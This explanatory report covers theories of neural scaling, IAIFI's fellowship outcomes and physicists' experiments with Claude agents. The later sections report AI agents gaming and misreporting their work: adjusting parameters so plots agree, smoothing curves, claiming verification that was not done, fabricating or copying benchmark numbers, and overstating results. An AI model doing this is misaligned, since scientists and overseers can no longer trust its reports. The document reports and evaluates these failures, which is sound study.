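Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that both patterns have the same cause. They assume that prediction depends on a very long list of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to

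k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. If every missing quantum does the same damage whenever it is needed, the loss that remains after learning n of them is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α/α

The remaining loss therefore falls as n^−α. With α = 0.1, learning ten times as many skills leaves 79% (10^−0.1) of the loss, and halving the loss takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many skills. Each new skill brings a sudden improvement, but it affects so few predictions that the total loss appears to fall smoothly.

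If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss falls at the same rate with size as with n. Adding data reduces the loss slightly less. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, ten times as much data provides less than ten times as many quanta, because rarer quanta have fewer examples. The exponent becomes α/(α + 1), or 0.091 for α = 0.1, and the tenfold increase leaves 81% of the loss.

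The researchers tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle uses three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the network has to determine whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Extra digits identify the puzzle. The researchers set α to 0.4, so the first puzzle appeared about 25 times as often as the tenth. The total loss fell smoothly as they used larger networks or more data, roughly as the theory predicts, while the networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent.

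This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the researchers had built the list of skills into the data. To see whether language has the same structure, they examined Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Across the first six models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh and largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, didn't fit the trend, and they left it out. Some individual tokens became easy to predict at one particular model size, as if they depended on a single skill. Predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most tokens depend on many skills.

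They also tried to find the quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens, they calculated how the smallest Pythia model's parameters would have to change to improve the prediction, and grouped tokens that called for similar changes. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

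This agreement is weak evidence because the test could hardly have failed. An exponent between −1.04 and −1.44 means that α could be anything from 0.04 to 0.44. Ten times as many skills would leave 91% of the loss if α were 0.04, but only 36% if it were 0.44. Michaud and colleagues call the measurement "quite imprecise". They also say that their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might explain language models more simply.

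Other researchers have found further problems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that the groups often don't correspond to skills people can recognize, and the model usually treats skills as independent even though some clearly build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. In the alternative "Domino model", a network learns skills one after another, each in about the same time, so the loss falls as fast with training as with network size.

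Even so, the quantization model has been useful to people who build language models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to offer a plausible reason why a more expressive design should improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for training when text is scarce. Neither paper confirms that quanta exist.

If quanta exist, Michaud and colleagues write, understanding a network would amount to listing its quanta, which people might be able to translate into something like computer code. Developers might also predict when a new ability will appear by estimating how often it would help with the training text. The institute can fairly claim this work because the paper lists IAIFI as an affiliation and acknowledges its NSF award.

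### Scaling laws from crowded representations

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which Liu, Liu and Gore presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, gives a different explanation. A language model represents each token as a vector with m components, where m is the model's width. Only m directions can all be at right angles to each other, but a model needs to represent many more features than that. It therefore uses directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition, and this overlap makes the features interfere with each other.

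The amount of interference depends on geometry. The squares of the m components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/m, and so does the squared overlap between two random directions. If this interference causes the loss, doubling the width m should halve the loss, however often each feature occurs. In a toy model with strong superposition, the loss did fall as 1/m. The researchers then compared the prediction with four families of open language models and measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

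IAIFI's connection to this paper is slight. The conference slides list only MIT's physics and mechanical engineering departments. The link is through Ziming Liu, whom IAIFI described as a junior investigator in September 2024 and as an alum a year later. The paper came out in May 2025, so Liu was probably a member for at least part of the work. The institute's research site also features an earlier scaling paper by Liu, Gore and others, which treats neurons as a limited resource that different tasks compete for. IAIFI notes there that the researchers had confirmed the paper's main assumption only on toy problems.

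### Testing the two explanations on larger models

The superposition account conflicts with the quantization model over what determines the exponent. If skills cause the scaling law, then training a model on text with a different mix of skills should change how fast the loss falls. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that it should change only the size of the loss, not the exponent. They combine superposition with two other mechanisms in one formula:

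L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures the amount of training, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. L₀ is the minimum loss, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. The one-third comes from softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The depth term rests on the assumption that layers make partly independent errors, which average out. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the part of the loss that depends on size is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters reduces that part to 46% of its previous value.

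Liu and Gore's formula leaves 46% of the loss above the floor when a model becomes ten times larger, while the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia would leave 83% of the loss. Much of the gap may come from the floor, which Michaud and colleagues don't appear to have subtracted in that fit. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, of which 2 is the floor. Making it ten times larger reduces the loss to 2.46 by Liu and Gore's formula, a fall of 18%. A plain power law with an exponent of 0.083 gives a fall of 17%. The two would be hard to tell apart until the model grew tenfold again, when the falls would be 10% and 17%.

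The quantization model also allows a floor, so it could be consistent with an exponent of 1/3. The group sizes would then have an exponent of −1.33, slightly closer to the measured −1.24 than the original prediction. The Pythia results therefore can't show which explanation is right.

Liu and Gore tested their formula on three families of models. Pythia supported the training term well, but its models vary too little in size to give much evidence about width and depth. The Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, supported all three terms once the researchers left out models with too little training. Two earlier analyses of Chinchilla had found exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 for the amount of data, on either side of the predicted 1/3. In the third family, Farseer, width is always proportional to depth, so the researchers could test only the combined effect of width and depth,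 which also fit the formula.

These tests use real language models, so they provide stronger evidence than tests on a toy problem. But in the main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, so a good fit shows that their exponents are possible, not that the proposed mechanisms produce them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the superposition paper, whose measurements come from the last part of a language model, where it scores each possible token. These measurements don't show what causes the loss in the rest of the network. The toy model's exponent can also depend on the data after all, if some features are much rarer than others. Liu and Gore say their hypothesis needs more testing.

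The formula also predicts the best ratio of a model's width to its number of layers, which is about 64 for Chinchilla. Most of the models that Liu and Gore examined are close to that ratio. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, so the exact choice hardly matters. Developers had probably already found good ratios by trial and error, so here the theory mainly explains their choices rather than improving them.

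## Training researchers, and the arrival of AI agents in physics

Fellows and students did much of the research described so far, and IAIFI lists training as one of its primary goals. Many of its alumni have good jobs, though it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed to that. Some members have started giving whole research projects to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as code to carry out a task over many steps. The agents are very fast, but it often takes a physicist to notice their mistakes.

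### The fellowship

IAIFI offers three-year fellowships to people who have recently finished a doctorate in physics, astrophysics, statistics, computer science or a related field. Each fellow has two mentors, one from physics and one from AI, and substantial freedom to choose projects. Fellows can take on projects that fall between two research groups. Such projects may otherwise go unfunded, because most postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) depend on one professor's grant.

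In its call for fellows starting in 2027, IAIFI says the pay is around 15% above MIT's minimum for postdocs. It expects to hire one to four people a year, depending on funding and the applicants, whereas in its 2022 call it aimed for three.

MIT News reported in June 2026 that eight fellows had finished and three of them had faculty posts. The numbers have since gone up. IAIFI's *Alumni* names eight former fellows without counting Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, who has returned as a senior investigator. That makes nine:

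| Former fellow | Research as a fellow | Latest listed position |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Albergo | Generative models | Assistant professor, Harvard |
| Carolina Cuesta-Lazaro | Cosmology | Assistant professor, New York University |
| Di Luo | Quantum physics | Assistant professor, UCLA |
| Siddharth Mishra-Sharma | Dark matter | Assistant professor, Boston University, and Anthropic |
| Anna Golubeva | Theory of deep learning | Research scientist, Anthropic |
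| Denis Boyda | Lattice field theory | Research scientist, Meta |
| Alex Gagliano | Exploding stars | Research scientist, PSI |
| Jessie Micallef | Neutrinos | Postdoc, Tufts |
| Ge Yang | Reinforcement learning | Postdoc, MIT, also working on a startup |

Four faculty posts out of nine is a good result, but with such a small sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

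There is also no comparison group, and IAIFI chose people who were likely to succeed anyway. Albergo had helped invent flow-based sampling for lattice field theory five years before becoming a fellow, and he also belonged to Harvard's Society of Fellows. He would probably have become a professor without IAIFI. A fairer test would compare the fellows with the candidates IAIFI interviewed but didn't hire.

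The fellows' research is better evidence of what the program adds. In 2022, the physicist Mishra-Sharma and the AI researcher Yang, who were in the same group of fellows, published a neural-network method for reconstructing galaxies whose light has been bent by gravity. In August 2025, IAIFI announced that Gagliano and Ashley Villar, a senior investigator, had led the discovery of a new type of supernova.

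### From fellow to Anthropic to Boston University

Mishra-Sharma earned a doctorate at Princeton with a thesis on dark matter and was an IAIFI fellow from September 2021 to July 2024. According to his CV (2026), he then joined Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. There he worked on comparing the internal workings of different models and co-wrote a paper on finding hidden objectives in them. In September 2025 he became an assistant professor at Boston University, now one of IAIFI's partners. His CV listed both jobs as current in July 2026.

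Some people will see moves like this as a waste of public money. The NSF pays for fellowships to support open research, and companies such as Anthropic and Meta can easily afford to train their own staff. IAIFI's dates also suggest that two fellows left early. Golubeva's three-year fellowship should have ended in 2024 and Boyda's in 2025, but each took a job at a company the year before.

MIT News takes the opposite view, that jobs in industry show how widely useful the fellows' skills are. This view has some merit, since IAIFI aims to understand AI and the most capable models are inside companies. Mishra-Sharma has also brought industry experience back to a university, though this is only one case.

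Some of these people might otherwise have gone into finance. Eric Metodiev, who helped invent the classification method that CMS used in its anomaly search, now works for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and two other former junior investigators are at trading firms. Physicists who join AI companies are at least still working on AI, and some continue to publish.

### The summer school, the doctorate and the course

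IAIFI's summer school for doctoral students received nearly 600 applications in 2026 for about 100 places, and the organizers expected another 300 people to join online. The school offers lectures, tutorials and group coding projects, and past participants strongly recommend it. The applications are good evidence that students want this training, but they don't show how much students learn or whether the school changes what they do next.

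MIT has awarded 20 doctorates through its program in physics, statistics and data science since 2021. The physics department runs the program with MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, and MIT News says only that IAIFI "helped shape" such programs. Doctorates usually take five years or more, so anyone who graduated in the first few years must have started before the institute opened in 2020.

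Phil Harris and Isaac Chuang of IAIFI also created a course on computational data science in physics. MIT students take it as Course 8.16, and anyone can take it free online through MITx. The course could reach far more people than the fellowship, but its value depends on how many finish it.

### Supervising Claude through a calculation

In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and IAIFI investigator, tested whether Claude could do a project suitable for a second-year graduate student. His *Vibe Physics* describes the experiment in detail.

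The project concerned the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. A number called the C-parameter describes its shape, from 0 for two narrow jets to 1 for an even spray in all directions. If only three particles come out, C can't exceed 0.75, so the simplest calculation predicts a sudden drop there. Real collisions also produce low-energy gluons, which smooth out the drop. The corrections for these gluons involve powers of

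L = ln(1/|C − 0.75|)

which grows without limit near the drop. At C = 0.76, L is about 4.6. The strength of the strong force is about 0.12 at typical collider energies, so a correction of size 0.12 × L² is about 2.5 times as large as the term it is supposed to correct. Physicists therefore have to add up the largest terms from every order of the calculation, which they call resummation.

Schwartz first asked several leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then guided Claude Opus 4.5 step by step. He could only type instructions and paste in work by GPT and Gemini, and couldn't edit any files or paste in his own calculations. The three models drafted a plan, which Claude divided into 102 tasks. After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional, but Schwartz found serious problems when he read it closely.

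| Problem | Who caught it |
|---|---|
| Claude moved on after 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage | Schwartz |
| Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's notes | Claude, when Schwartz told it to compare them |
| Claude adjusted parameters to make plots agree | Schwartz |
| Claude dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot and smoothed the curve | Schwartz |
| The paper's central formula came from a different physical system | Schwartz, after hours of checking |
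| Claude assumed the wrong effect of low-energy radiation on C | Claude, when Schwartz told it to start again |
| Some calculations lacked necessary terms | Schwartz, after all three models had missed them |

Claude also said it had verified results when it hadn't. The most revealing error was in the central formula, because the rest of the paper depended on it. Once Schwartz said which part was wrong, Claude derived a replacement and corrected the formula. Finding the mistake was the hard part, and Schwartz needed to know the physics to do it.

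The project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student, and concludes that Claude made his research ten times faster. His estimates imply a speedup of about 6 to 11 times over working alone. These are guesses about a single project, which he chose because he was confident he could do it himself. Anthropic published the account and has an interest in Claude's success, although the long list of Claude's failures makes the account more believable. Duraisamy (2026), in *The final few feet*, calls the account the clearest description so far of how AI can affect theoretical science, and argues that the scientist's interaction with the model is what matters, at least for now.

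### Agents with less supervision

Mishra-Sharma tried a similar experiment outside his own specialty. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude could keep checking its results against those of CLASS, a program cosmologists already trusted. The aim was to agree within 0.1%, about as closely as the two standard programs agree with each other.

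After a few days of work, with only occasional checks from Mishra-Sharma, the new program agreed with CLASS to within 1%. But it wasn't consistently accurate enough for serious use. For a while, Claude tested it with only one set of cosmological parameters, and it spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have seen immediately.

Harris's group went further by removing nearly all human supervision. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 short descriptions of six measurements to make with old collider data. One agent carried out each analysis, while others reviewed it and sent it back for corrections. The paper lists IAIFI as an affiliation, and Samuel Bright-Thonney is a current fellow.

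Particle physicists usually hide the most important data until they have settled on a method, so that they can't adjust the method to get the answer they expect. The agents followed this practice. They first analyzed 10% of the hidden data and needed a person's approval to look at the rest. Each analysis took about 10 hours on a $200-a-month subscription.

Eight of the nine numbers that the researchers could compare with published values were within two standard deviations. The exception, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations below the published value. Some of the agreement means little because the uncertainties were so large. For one Higgs boson decay, Claude measured a rate of 1.20 ± 1.13 times the predicted one, while CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. A rate of zero, meaning no such decays, is only about one standard deviation from Claude's result.

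Claude's first answer from the full Higgs data was 0.34. It then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the background with a direct measurement, which changed the answer to 1.20. This was a sensible improvement, but Claude made it after seeing the result, which hiding the data is meant to prevent. An earlier mistake in a statistical test had made every fit look almost perfect until Claude corrected it.

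One of the six measurements appears to be new. It maps the angles and momenta of the radiation inside jets from electron–positron collisions. Moreno and colleagues call it a candidate result because there is no earlier measurement to check it against. Automated review helped when an agent reading the first draft noticed that the draft overstated its claims, but the agents often identified a problem correctly and then didn't fix it.

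### Controlled tests

These demonstrations show what agents can do, but they don't show how often the agents succeed. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*, measured this with ten tasks from four CMS searches. Mishra-Sharma was one of the authors. Each agent had to simulate a hypothetical particle and predict how many collisions would pass the published selection. It had 2.5 hours for each attempt and three attempts at each task. The score compares the predicted counts ŷₖ with the reference counts yₖ:

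d = √( Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ² )

If every prediction is 33% too high, d is 0.33. The passing mark was also 0.33, because that was the worst score a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7 got on any task. Even the best agents working alone passed only some of the tasks. They predicted the shape of the distribution better than the total number of collisions. Predicting the total requires the right production rate, amount of data and decay probabilities, and a mistake in one of these can make every number in the plot wrong without changing its shape.

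The researchers used another AI model to check whether the answers came from real simulations. In about 6% of 364 runs, the agent had made up its numbers or copied them. Most of these runs used smaller models. The time limit also made some agents' answers less accurate. In one run, Opus 4.7 found and fixed an error in its simulation but ran out of time to finish the corrected version, so it submitted the old numbers.

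Agents do worse when they have to discover something new. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which Mishra-Sharma and Cuesta-Lazaro co-wrote, models run experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. The best of 11 models worked out only about half the worlds. The models consistently failed when a world contained something hidden, such as an extra dimension. The model that predicted motion most accurately didn't explain it best.

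A test of open-ended research in AI gave an even weaker result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' reports also overstated their results. The test was demanding, because it compared the agents with one successful human idea, and many human ideas fail. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* came to a similar conclusion from two other projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers who had posed the same questions in unpublished papers rejected the results.

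These last two tests were about AI research, so they may not predict how agents would do in physics. Models are also changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Yet in November 2026, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

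### Whether training in both fields is still worth it

One argument that this training is becoming more valuable is that catching an AI agent's mistakes can take knowledge of both physics and AI. Schwartz spotted the wrong formula because he knew the physics, and he distrusted a plot that looked too good because he had learned how Claude behaves. Someone with only one of these skills might have missed one of the problems. An expert with both can also do much more than before. Schwartz now runs four or five projects at once. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) reports that a supervised agent reproduced four published values to within about 2%, and emphasizes how quickly a researcher can test alternatives.

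If calculations become much easier, choosing the right problem may also become a larger part of being a good physicist. Schwartz thinks models generate plenty of ideas but lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to produce results.

On the other hand, much of AI training for physicists is learning to write code and build neural networks, which agents already do well. A physicist who once needed a collaborator in computer science, or three years as a fellow, may now need only a subscription to an AI agent. Mishra-Sharma got a nearly working cosmology program from an agent without being an expert on such programs. Agents are also starting to review each other's work, so trained physicists' advantage in catching mistakes may not last either.

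Schwartz expects models to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoc by about March 2027. His slide at a careers session for young physicists read, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" (Chua 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*). He advises students to learn to use the models and to consider hands-on experimental work.

For the next few years, the first argument looks stronger for people who are already experts, but this is less clear for students. Moreno and colleagues argue that writing analysis code teaches students little after a short initial period, and want to change how physicists train them. Schwartz is glad to hand such work to an agent, but calls it one of the main ways graduate students learn. If he is right, students who hand it over may never learn to recognize a wrong answer. Mishra-Sharma did learn a surprising amount of cosmology by reading the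 log of Claude's changes and looking up what he didn't understand, but he already had a doctorate in physics.
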